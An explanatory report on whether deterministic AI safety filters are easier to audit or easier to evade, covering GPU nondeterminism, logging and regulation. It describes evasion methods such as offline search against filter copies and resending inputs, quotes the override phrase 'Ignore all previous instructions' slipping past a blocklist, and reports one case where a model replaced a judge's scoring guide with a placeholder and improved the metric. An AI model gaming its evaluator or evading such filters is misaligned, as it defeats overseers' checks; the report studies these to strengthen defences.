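# Deterministic Safety Filters: Ease of Audit and Ease of Evasion

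## What is a deterministic safety filter, and what is the dispute about?

A safety filter is a check that allows or blocks something an AI system receives, writes or tries to do. It may be a list of banned phrases, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text, a second language model used as a judge, or ordinary code that inspects each action before it runs. A deterministic safety filter gives the same verdict whenever it gets the same input in the same state. This lets auditors repeat a decision and check it, but it also lets attackers work out in advance what will get through. People who study security disagree about which effect matters more, and some think a filter can be easy to audit without being easy to evade.

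The definitions are easiest to tell apart when written as functions. Let x be the item being inspected, and let the state be all other recorded information that the verdict depends on, such as the version of the rules, the weights of a trained model, or the money spent today.

- A deterministic filter computes f(x, state).
- A randomised filter computes f(x, state, r), where r is a fresh random draw for each decision.
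- A keyed filter computes f(x, state, k), where k is a secret key.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) uses nearly the first form. It defines a guard as a computable function of a prompt and an output that returns 1 to block and 0 to pass. The randomised form corresponds to what machine-learning theorists call a probabilistic classifier. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a function that assigns each input a probability distribution over labels, from which the system samples one. Someone who knows everything about such a filter except the draw can say how likely it is to block an input, but not whether it will do so this time. The keyed form is an ordinary deterministic filter to anyone who holds the key, but a good one is as hard to predict as a coin toss without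 it.

### A payment agent with two checks

Suppose a firm has an AI agent (a language model that can use tools) read suppliers' emails and pay their invoices. The firm puts two deterministic filters around it. One is an action gate, a rule in ordinary code outside the model that allows a payment only if the payee is on an approved list and the amount is $500 or less. The other is a learned filter, a trained model that scores incoming messages and blocks those that look like fraud or prompt injection (text planted to hijack the agent's instructions). The learned filter misses 1 harmful message in 1,000.

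The firm is invented, but its gate resembles real advice. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks any purchase over $500 and requires the user to confirm purchases between $100 and $500.

A miss is a harmful input that the filter lets through, and a false alarm is a harmless one that it blocks. Both checks produce both errors, even though the gate applies its rule perfectly. The gate passes a forged $480 invoice in the name of an approved printer and blocks a genuine one for $650. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) distinguishes two standards. Authorisation security means that no forbidden action runs, while overall safety means that no harm results. A gate cannot guarantee overall safety, since a user with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

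Reducing one kind of error usually raises the other, so a filter's miss rate means little without its false-alarm rate. A filter that blocks everything, for example, has no misses. In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji and Wang (2026) tested a filter that combines a language model's reading of the text with explicit rules. On XSTest, a benchmark for chatbot refusals, the system with this filter complied with 0.5% of unsafe requests and refused 14.4% of harmless ones. With a language model as judge instead, the rates were 6.0% and 5.2%.

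Because the learned filter is deterministic, its "1 in 1,000" figure means that, on average, one of every thousand harmful messages passes every time anyone sends it and the other 999 never pass. A randomised filter with the same average might instead give every harmful message a 1-in-1,000 chance of passing on each attempt. Routine traffic would not reveal the difference, but it would matter a great deal to an attacker. Getting past the deterministic filter requires finding a message that always passes, while an attacker facing the randomised one could resend the same message until it passes.

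### Four things determinism is not

A filter is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. A classifier with fixed weights and a fixed threshold meets this definition, leaving aside whether real hardware repeats the arithmetic exactly. Chatbots vary their answers largely because the software around them samples each next word, and a classifier that returns a score has no need to sample. A rule, meanwhile, can be random, such as a few lines of ordinary code that randomly pick one payment in twenty for human review. Much of the writing on AI agents uses "deterministic" differently, usually to mean "not a language model". Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls "hard" enforcement deterministic and describes enforcement by machine-learning models as stochastic in nature. Díaz and colleagues likewise call rule engines deterministic, "testable and auditable",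 and list trained guard models among defences that are "non-deterministic".

The advantage claimed for deterministic filters is real. An engineer can read a spending limit and predict how it will treat a payment that nobody has yet tried, which no one can do by reading the weights of a neural network. This advantage comes from people being able to understand the filter, and it would remain even if the network always gave the same answer to the same input. Baracaldo describes a system, Conseca, that shows how a filter's being understandable differs from its being deterministic. In Conseca, a language model drafts a policy for each task and ordinary code then enforces it. Although the enforcement is deterministic, the drafting can produce different policies for the same request on two occasions.

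A deterministic filter also need not be public. A bank can keep fixed fraud rules secret for years, and a randomised filter can have open source code. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues analyse an attacker who has the whole classifier, including its architecture, and can make unlimited queries, but doesn't know the random draw, which is the only thing hidden from them.

A deterministic filter may also change. If the firm retrains its learned filter every night and records which version produced each verdict, the version is part of the state and the filter still meets the definition. A gate with a daily cap also meets it, though it might allow a $400 payment in the morning and block an identical one in the afternoon because the running total has risen.

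Finally, a deterministic filter can still be wrong, and it will repeat its mistake every time it gets the same input. *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) presents a demonstration refund agent with what it calls deterministic checks. One check blocks any prompt that contains a phrase from a short list, which includes "ignore previous instructions". Saboo and Dong's own sample attack opens with "Ignore all previous instructions". The extra word prevents a match, and the prompt contains no other phrase on the list, so the check as printed lets the attack through. Another check is meant to limit refunds to the value of a $149 order by blocking any update to the orders table whose text lacks the string "149.00". It would block an honest $20 refund but allow a $10,000 refund if "149.00" appeared anywhere else in the command. This is teaching code,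 and the second check does stop the simple $10,000 update in the published tests.

### What the attacker has and what the attacker can try

An attacker with white-box access has the filter's code, weights and threshold, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and observe verdicts. The related distinction between offline search and online probing matters more for the dispute. In offline search, the attacker looks for inputs the filter misses by testing a copy or imitation of it, so the defender sees none of the attempts. Online probing uses the live filter, where the defender can log attempts and respond.

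In the payment example, an attacker drawing harmful messages at random would need about 1,000 tries on average to find one that the learned filter misses. Those tries would take some computing time on a copy of the filter, but against the live system they would also leave about 999 blocked messages in the firm's logs. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C writes that attackers will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal one in its early stages.

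Once an attacker has found a harmful message that the filter lets through, the filter's average error rate no longer indicates the likely damage. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an adversary, σ the probability that the adversary then gets something harmful past the filter, and λ the minimum cost of such a success. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, however accurate the filter is on ordinary traffic. Suppose 1 message in 200 comes from an attacker and a success costs the firm $400. If the attacker sends harmful messages at random, σ is 1 in 1,000 and the bound is a fifth of a cent per message. If the attacker has found a message that reliably gets through the same filter, σ is 1 and the bound is $2 per message.

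An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack for it. Defences that do well against a fixed list of old attacks often fail against adaptive attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment with an automated attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds in response to what the defender did. Across nine defence configurations and more than 20,000 attacks, every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in application code, which checked each response before delivery, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the task suited the filter, because the attacker was trying to extract particular secrets that the experimenters had planted, and code can look for a known secret far more easily than for "harm".

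### Three things people mean by an audit

"Easy to audit" can mean different things, so people who use the phrase can talk past each other. One meaning is replay, in which an auditor reruns a recorded decision and confirms the verdict. A deterministic filter allows this if the firm kept the input and the filter's state. A randomised filter allows it only if the firm also logged each random draw.

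Auditing a filter can mean proving that a property holds for all inputs. For the payment gate, the proof is short. The code compares every amount with $500 before any payment runs, so no payment above $500 runs, whatever the model writes. Bhattarai and Vu prove a general version of this guarantee, provided that the check is correct, deterministic and free of language models, and that no action can bypass it. Such a guarantee is harder to get for a filter on text. Amer and colleagues show that when a model can produce any string, an error-free guard exists only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but not for policies about what a text will cause, in the idealised forms that they analyse. For rules defined by meaning or effect, they recommend writing down a tolerated error rate, along with the conditions of use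 and the adversary it assumes.

The remaining sense of "audit" is estimating such a rate, and determinism helps much less with this. An auditor who tests the learned filter on 10,000 harmful messages should expect about 10 misses, and a count of 10 would put the true rate between 5 and 18 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The calculation is the same for a randomised filter. The estimate also depends on where the test messages come from. Zero leaks in 15,000 attacks would bound the leak rate at about 1 in 5,000 if the attacks were independent draws from a fixed population, but an adaptive attacker's attempts violate that assumption.

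### Who holds what

Many authors who work on agent security hold that only fixed gates outside the model are dependable. Bhattarai and Vu write that "probabilistic compliance is not compliance", because a single successful attack can be enough to steal credentials. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds that an attacker cannot "convince" a rule evaluator that sits outside the model's context. David C's post for the NCSC also asks designers to focus on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" that constrain what a system can do.

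This defence covers fixed rules about actions, not every fixed filter. The same NCSC post warns against blocking known bad phrases, because an attacker can keep rephrasing. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) further limits the case for gates to situations where the system's state determines whether an action breaks the policy, the tool would otherwise allow the action, and the agent's tasks actually lead to the violation.

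Game theorists observe that attackers can search for ways around a fixed filter, and conclude that defenders should randomise. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model an attacker who weighs the reward of an attack against the penalty for being detected, and find that "the defender must randomize the classification rule". Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, argue that for any deterministic classifier, some randomised classifier performs better, at least against an adversary who incurs a small penalty for each attack. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues dispute how widely that result applies.

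Advocates of moving-target defence reach a similar conclusion from engineering. They change a system's configuration over time so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016), at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, present this as a way to make attacks harder and costlier by making computer systems less static. The glossary entry for *moving target defense* from NIST, the US standards institute, also describes raising the cost of "probing and attack efforts". *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) applies the idea to language models by randomising how the software assembles prompts, whose predictable structure it treats as the weakness.

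Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view of learned filters in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, advising designers to avoid randomness whenever possible. They argue that an attacker who can resubmit the same input will eventually get through by chance, and that randomness makes it harder for testers to tell a strong defence from a weak one.

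The agent-security authors and the game theorists disagree less than they seem to, because they mostly have different filters in mind. An attacker who reads the payment gate's code learns that the limit is $500 but still has no way to exceed it, while an attacker with a copy of the learned filter can search it for attacks it misses. Lucas and colleagues and the game theorists do disagree about the same kind of filter, a trained classifier under attack, and much of that disagreement comes from different assumptions about what an attacker risks by trying. Dritsoula and colleagues assume that the attacker is penalized when detected, while Lucas and colleagues assume that the attacker can try again easily and safely.

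Cryptographers offer a way around the choice. Since the nineteenth century, their field has worked on the principle that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A filter built on this principle would have a published design and a secret key. An auditor with the key could recompute every verdict, while an attacker without it could not test attacks on a copy. The attacker could still probe the live filter, and the firm would have to decide whom to trust with the key.

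## What does determinism give an auditor, and do model-based filters have it?

At its most basic, determinism lets an auditor recompute an old verdict. Suppose a supplier complains that the firm's learned filter blocked its invoice in March. The auditor takes the stored message, loads the model version the firm used that day and runs the check again. If the verdict is the same, the two sides know what the filter did and only need to settle whether it should have blocked the invoice. If the verdict is different, either the log is incomplete or the firm did not reach its decision the way it says it did.

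The code alone is not enough to verify a past decision. Joshua Kroll, a systems engineer writing for a London School of Economics blog in 2016, gives the example of a computerised lottery. A reviewer can read the program and see that it picks a winner at random, but cannot confirm that the right person won if the random numbers came from the time of day or mouse movements, which nobody can recreate afterwards. Kroll adds that publishing code does not show that the operator used it rather than deciding on a whim. Replaying the decision resolves that doubt only if the firm could not have edited the log, and ensuring that requires cryptography.

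Determinism also makes versions easier to compare. Before replacing the learned filter, an engineer can run last month's messages through the old and new versions and list every message on which they disagree. If both versions are deterministic, the update caused every disagreement. Otherwise, random variation may have caused most of them. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 judge which of two models had better answered each of 500 prompts, then changed the judge's instructions to put accuracy first. The outcome changed on 26.9% of prompts. But rerunning the judge with the same instructions, old or new, changed about 20% of outcomes, so the new instructions accounted for only about 7 points.

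Errors are also harder to trace to their cause when verdicts vary between runs. To find out why the filter blocked an honest invoice, the auditor can delete one sentence at a time and rerun the check. With a deterministic filter, if the verdict changes when the auditor deletes the sentence about new bank details, that sentence mattered. If verdicts vary even on identical input, the auditor needs many runs per deletion to tell an effect from chance.

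For simple rules, an auditor can also prove that something holds for all inputs, as with the payment gate's $500 limit. Such a proof doesn't need determinism. If the gate also sent one payment in twenty to a human at random, the limit would still hold and the proof would be just as short. The proof does need simple code, because, as Kroll points out, no method can work out what every possible program will do, so reviewers depend on programmers to write code that people can check.

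### A repeatable verdict can still be wrong

Replaying a verdict can show that it is repeatable, but this does not make it correct. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran most of the moderation systems in their benchmark five times on the same prompts. ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard model, caught only 18.3% of the harmful requests, and that rate did not measurably change between runs, so an auditor would not have discovered the problem by replaying its verdicts.

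A chain of software can also work exactly as specified and still give a bad result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model kept rewriting the instructions of another, the judge, which rated code from 1 to 5. At one point the first model replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose that contained no ratings, and the surrounding software filled in a default of 3, as it would have done again in a replay. Because 3 happened to be close to the average human rating, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

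### What a sample of tests can establish

Replay checks a single decision, so to estimate how often a filter misses harmful messages, an auditor has to test a sample of them. If the filter misses a fraction p of harmful messages, the chance of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without a miss, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 tests. This also holds for a randomised filter, because the bound depends only on the average chance that a harmful message gets through.

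Determinism helps when the auditor cares about one particular message, such as an attack that has already worked on another company. A single run shows how a deterministic filter will treat that message, as long as the state stays the same, but gives little evidence about a randomised filter. To show with 95% confidence that a randomised filter lets the message through less than 0.1% of the time, the auditor needs to see it blocked 2,995 times in a row, the point at which 0.999ⁿ falls below 5%. Testing 1,000 known attacks this way takes about 3 million runs, compared with 1,000 for a deterministic filter. This is part of why Lucas and colleagues think randomness hinders evaluators.

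An auditor with inside access can often avoid most of that work. If the filter picks at random among ten fixed classifiers and the auditor knows the odds of each, running all ten once on a message gives the exact chance that the message passes.

An auditor learns nothing more about a deterministic filter's miss rate by rerunning it on the same test set. In BELLS-O, the guard model Qwen3Guard-8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests, with a run-to-run margin of ±0.0 points. The 95% interval that accounted for the size of the test set was much wider, from 93.4% to 96.1%, because the set had 1,100 harmful prompts, and only testing on new prompts would narrow that interval. Waibl and colleagues found the same pattern in every system they tested repeatedly.

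These bounds also hold only if the auditor's tests resemble what the filter will face, so they don't apply to a message that an attacker has found by offline search. Even a benchmark of attacks may not include such messages. Waibl and colleagues tested 13 jailbreak techniques but left out prompts that software had tuned against a particular model, partly because such prompts are tied to that model.

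### Why a model can give two verdicts on one input

A trained model with fixed weights is a deterministic function on paper. Whether it behaves like one on a real server is another matter.

A language model writes by scoring every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. At a setting called temperature zero, the software always chooses the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random, so the same prompt should produce the same text. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

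The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, on an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to such a large number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Running a model means adding up many long lists of numbers, and a GPU may split a list into pieces and combine the subtotals. Servers process requests in batches to save time, and the batch size affects how the GPU splits the lists. When traffic rises or falls, the batch size changes, which changes the order of the additions and the last digits of the scores. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

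The unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their work usually doesn't cause a model's outputs to vary, though many engineers had blamed it. Thinking Machines Lab found that it plays no part in ordinary inference, and that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave bit-for-bit identical results. There are exceptions. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a model on Nvidia's H100 GPU with one prompt at a time, which ruled out batching as a cause, and still got different texts from the same prompt. They traced the variation to one default software component, and it stopped when they switched that component off.

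Under the earlier definitions, the batch size is part of the state. If the firm doesn't record it, a deterministic filter looks like a randomised one to the auditor. This accidental randomness is a poor substitute for deliberate randomness, because nobody has chosen the odds and an attacker whose message scores close to the threshold may get it through by resending it at a busier time of day.

The effect of noise depends on how the filter reaches its verdict. If a classifier compares a single score with a threshold, noise can change the verdict only by moving the score to the other side of the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, a message that scores 0.79 will pass every time unless the noise reaches 0.01. A language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict is more sensitive to noise, because whenever two possible next words are nearly tied, noise can change which one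 the model picks and alter the rest of the reasoning.

### How often verdicts change

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 mostly fit this account. For *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers on tasks such as sentiment and topic, then changed one server setting at a time. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.00001. With bf16, a less precise 16-bit format, the same change moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points, but labels changed mostly where the top two classes had been close.

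Other settings had larger effects. Servers often pad short texts with blanks so that every text in a batch has the same length. In the classifiers built on GPT-2, an older language model, this padding shifted the position number of every real word, which changed the label in about a fifth of comparisons. One 8-bit format set its numerical scale from the whole batch, so a message's label could depend on other users' messages in the same batch, and an auditor could not reproduce such a label from the message alone. With batches of 256, this changed about 3.7% of labels for the most sensitive type of classifier.

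*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal values as it runs. Some companies use such probes to watch for misuse, though the ones tested classified film reviews and spam. When the model read identical text, changes in batch size and number format altered 0.076% of verdicts. With 32-bit numbers and only the batch size changing, none of 201,960 verdicts changed. However, the same changes sometimes led the model to write different text, and in those cases 12.9% of verdicts changed. A filter that checks a model's output can therefore be almost perfectly repeatable on identical text and still reach different verdicts on the same user request, because the model's output can vary.

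Specialised guard models also seem consistent from run to run. *ReasoningShield* (2025) reports that, over five runs, three versions of Llama Guard and two commercial moderation services showed no variation in F1, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms. General language models prompted to do the same job varied slightly, with standard deviations of up to 0.75 points.

But averages can stay nearly the same while individual verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. When Yorke ran the GPT-4.1 judge three times with the same instructions, at temperature zero and on a fixed model version, its overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. On average, 21.2% of individual outcomes changed between any two runs. Of the 105 that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one of the models and 49 towards the other. Close calls were the least stable.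 On a rerun, 43.4% of exact ties changed, compared with about 5% of the clearest results.

Asking the judge for a verdict without reasoning cut the share of verdicts that changed to between 2% and 7%. This is consistent with small differences growing as the model writes. The verdicts were not necessarily better, and in one such setup the judge called a tie on 43.5% of prompts, up from 18.5%.

A safety filter is probably more consistent than Yorke's judge, since it usually has only two possible answers and most of what it sees is clearly harmless. Consistency also depends heavily on the model. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5.2%.

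There is less evidence about safety decisions in particular, and some of it concerns models' own refusals instead of separate filters. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, gave three small models the same prompts under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer marked 0.51% of safety results as changed. When Kadadekar read 63 of the apparent changes, only 17 were real, which brought the estimate down to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the uncorrected rates ranged from zero to 2.4%. If a filter had a rate of 0.16% and checked a million messages a day, about 1,600 verdicts a day would depend on how busy the server was.

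Deliberate sampling causes far more variation than rounding does. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, the refusal decision from a single run matched the result of many runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature 1. Setting the temperature to zero is the obvious first step for a firm that uses a language model as a filter.

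### What the fixes cost

The most direct fix is to make the GPU add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With software that does this, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts about Feynman came out identical. Kadadekar tried it on 55 results that had seemed sensitive to batching, and 22 changed with the standard software but none with the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. The method slows the server down. In Thinking Machines Lab's early version, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. For classifiers, which do much less work per message, Kasa and colleagues measured delays 1.3 to 1.5 times as long with large batches, and almost no added delay when the server handled one message at a time.

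Another approach is to keep the shape of the batch fixed so that the order of additions doesn't change. Qi and colleagues did this by giving every request a fixed-width slot in a fixed-size batch. In their tests, this took less than 1% longer than ordinary batching and ran more than twice as fast as the order-fixing mode of vLLM, another popular program. However, their guarantee covers only one combination of hardware, software versions, number format and batch size, so an outside auditor with a different GPU could not count on getting the same result.

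More precise arithmetic makes token changes rarer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) finds that each tenfold gain in precision makes them about ten times rarer, but that they stop completely only when the arithmetic is exact. Training can also help a little. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes training models to prefer their top choice by a wider margin, which cut token changes by 35% with some loss of accuracy but could not rule them out.

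For a learned filter that gives a score, it may be enough to rerun the close calls. Kasa and colleagues recomputed only the low-margin predictions in a standard reference setting. They reran 22% of inputs and caught all 44 changed labels in a held-out test. Asking a judge repeatedly and taking a vote takes much more computation. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used two small OpenAI models at their default temperature and found that an average of 11 votes was needed for a 95% chance of matching the majority of 50 votes.

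So a firm that runs its own classifier can get near-perfect repeatability cheaply. Repeatability will cost more for a firm that relies on a model's long written reasoning, and may be unavailable to one that rents its model from another company.

### What a log must hold

To replay a verdict exactly, the auditor needs a record of everything that could have affected it:

- the exact input, including earlier messages if the filter considered them, and any text by another model that the filter was judging
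- the state, such as the version of the rules and the amount spent so far that day
- the model's weights, identified by a digital fingerprint as well as a name, with its tokenizer and any instructions it received
- the threshold, the temperature that the software really used, and any random draws
- the inference software and its version, the type and number of GPUs, the number format, the batch size and the padding
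- the raw score or written answer, the verdict, and any error along the way.

The log should include the technical settings because *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing just the number or version of GPUs can change a model's answers. If the filter takes its numerical scale from the batch, the log should include that scale too.

Leaving out the text that the filter judged is a particularly bad mistake, since the firm can't count on generating it again. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that ran four models twice on the same prompts at temperature zero. At most 1 response in 100 was identical across the two runs. The experiment also shows why errors belong in the log. Its software recorded a response as safe whenever the call to the judge failed, and did not save the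 number of failures, so nobody can tell how many of the "safe" verdicts came from the judge.

Several of these items are hard to obtain when a vendor hosts the model. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) used GPT-5-Nano as a judge and requested temperature zero, but the model runs at a fixed temperature of 1. The study saved and reused the judge's labels, which preserves its decisions but doesn't let anyone recompute them. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with runs from about six months earlier, made under somewhat different settings. GPT-5.2's detection rate for harmful requests had fallen by 4.3 points for reasons they couldn't identify, and they concluded that "a pinned model identifier does not pin the serving stack". Vendors also withdraw models. Ayyagari had planned to test an older version of Gemini, but Google removed it from its platform during the study.

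A logged score is useful even when exact replay is impossible, because an auditor can check how close it was to the threshold. Suppose the threshold was 0.80, the filter gave the supplier's invoice 0.97 in March, and a rerun on different hardware gives 0.969. Rounding almost certainly didn't decide that verdict. If the logged score was 0.801 and the rerun gives 0.799, rounding may well have decided it, and the supplier has good grounds for asking for a person to review the invoice.

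## What do regulators and standards bodies ask of a filter?

Official texts contain three requirements that people often confuse: that a system keep records, that it perform consistently, and that it give the same output for the same input. Only the last is determinism. A learned filter that catches 99.9% of harmful messages every month performs consistently, even if its verdicts on borderline messages change between runs.

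Most AI rules and guidance call for records and consistent performance. Determinism makes both easier to demonstrate, but almost none of these texts require it. Medical device and aviation regulators came closest to requiring it, and both later relaxed their positions.

### Keeping records

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of regulated products. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices would probably not count. *Article 12* of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor the system in use. The article does not mention model weights, random draws or batch sizes, so a company could comply and still be unable to replay a decision.

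The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to each match, and the people who verified the result. An auditor could use them to investigate a wrongful match, but might be unable to find wanted people the system missed, because the minimum does not include inputs that matched nobody.

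Guidance on AI agents covers logs in more detail but is not binding. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends logging tool use, permission changes and exchanges between agents. It also advises denying agents write access to the logs and requiring human approval to delete them. Even a complete log may not be enough. In one of the document's scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent and approves payments under the agent's identity, so the records look legitimate.

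Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026) likewise asks organisations to make agents' actions traceable. Australia's standard for government agents calls for "auditable decision records", according to Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI*. A randomised filter could satisfy all of this if its operator logged the random draws.

### Performing consistently

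The European Commission's text of *Article 15* uses language closer to determinism. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". The phrase "in those respects" means that the levels of performance must be consistent, not individual outputs. On this reading, a randomised filter with a stable miss rate could comply, and a deterministic filter whose miss rate rose as fraudsters changed their methods might not.

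Other parts of the article support that reading. It covers systems that continue to learn after release, which may treat the same input differently a month later. It also requires protection against "adversarial examples", inputs designed to make a model err, and lists detection and response alongside prevention. A company could not meet that requirement by showing that its filter always gives the same output for the same input.

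How much consistency is enough remains unsettled. Under the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on a system's purpose and the state of the art. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions. Technical standards should eventually supply detail, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

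The delay is one reason lawmakers postponed the rules. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 12 and 15 apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

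Another rule in the same regulation bears on filters much more directly. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned certain AI systems that can produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to produce such images. It also covers systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" such images when they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The recitals list prompt guardrails, content classifiers and output controls among the possible safeguards.

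Here "reproducible" describes the forbidden output, and the safeguards are judged by probability. The recitals treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Providers must account for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards and correct misuse that they observe or others report. A provider therefore needs evidence about attacks as well as ordinary use. A deterministic filter may make that evidence easier to collect, since one run shows how it treats a known attack. But if users share a prompt that always gets past the filter, the provider has a reproducible failure to fix.

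### Giving the same output for the same input

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came close to using determinism as a regulatory category. In a 2019 discussion paper on medical software, it defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result every time for the same input and does not change with use. Its examples included lookup tables, decision trees and complex classifiers, so a trained model could qualify. The FDA noted that the AI devices it had cleared or approved up to then were typically locked, but it wrote the paper to find a way to regulate devices that change.

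The definition requires both repeatability and staying unchanged. The FDA had difficulty with changes because a manufacturer might need a new review for each significant one, even if it made the device more accurate.

Congress wrote predetermined change control plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA explained them in final guidance two years later. In such a plan, a device manufacturer describes in advance the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A firm could manage its fraud filter the same way, by fixing in advance the data it will retrain on, the tests each version must pass and the conditions for going back to the previous version. Every version could be deterministic, and an auditor would know the rules for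 replacing it.

Aviation has an explicit requirement, but only for a narrow class of software. Authorities accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. The standard requires more evidence where failure would be more dangerous. For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. Such tests are hard to interpret if the program may behave differently on the next run.

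The previous version, DO-178B, was stricter about tools, the programs engineers use to build or check flight software. To rely on a tool in place of a step the standard required, engineers had to have it formally qualified. Only deterministic tools, which produced the same output for the same input in the same environment, could qualify.

In Order 8110.49, issued in 2003, the US Federal Aviation Administration told its staff that people often read the term "deterministic" too restrictively. A tool could count as deterministic even if its output varied, provided that someone had shown every possible variation to be correct. The order kept the strict reading for tools that affect the final program loaded onto the aircraft.

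That distinction also applies to filters. An auditor who cares only about the payment gate's $500 limit can accept random human reviews without knowing the random draws, because no draw can release a payment above the limit. If the draws decided whether the limit applied, the auditor would need to know them.

### Why cyber agencies want safeguards outside the model

The strongest official endorsement of "deterministic" safeguards is David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The post is non-binding advice from one of the centre's technical directors, and the word "deterministic" has made its reasoning easy to overlook.

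David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database treats whatever the user types as data. Language models have no equivalent, because they receive the developer's instructions and a supplier's email as one sequence of text and predict what comes next. He therefore thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and calls language models "inherently confusable".

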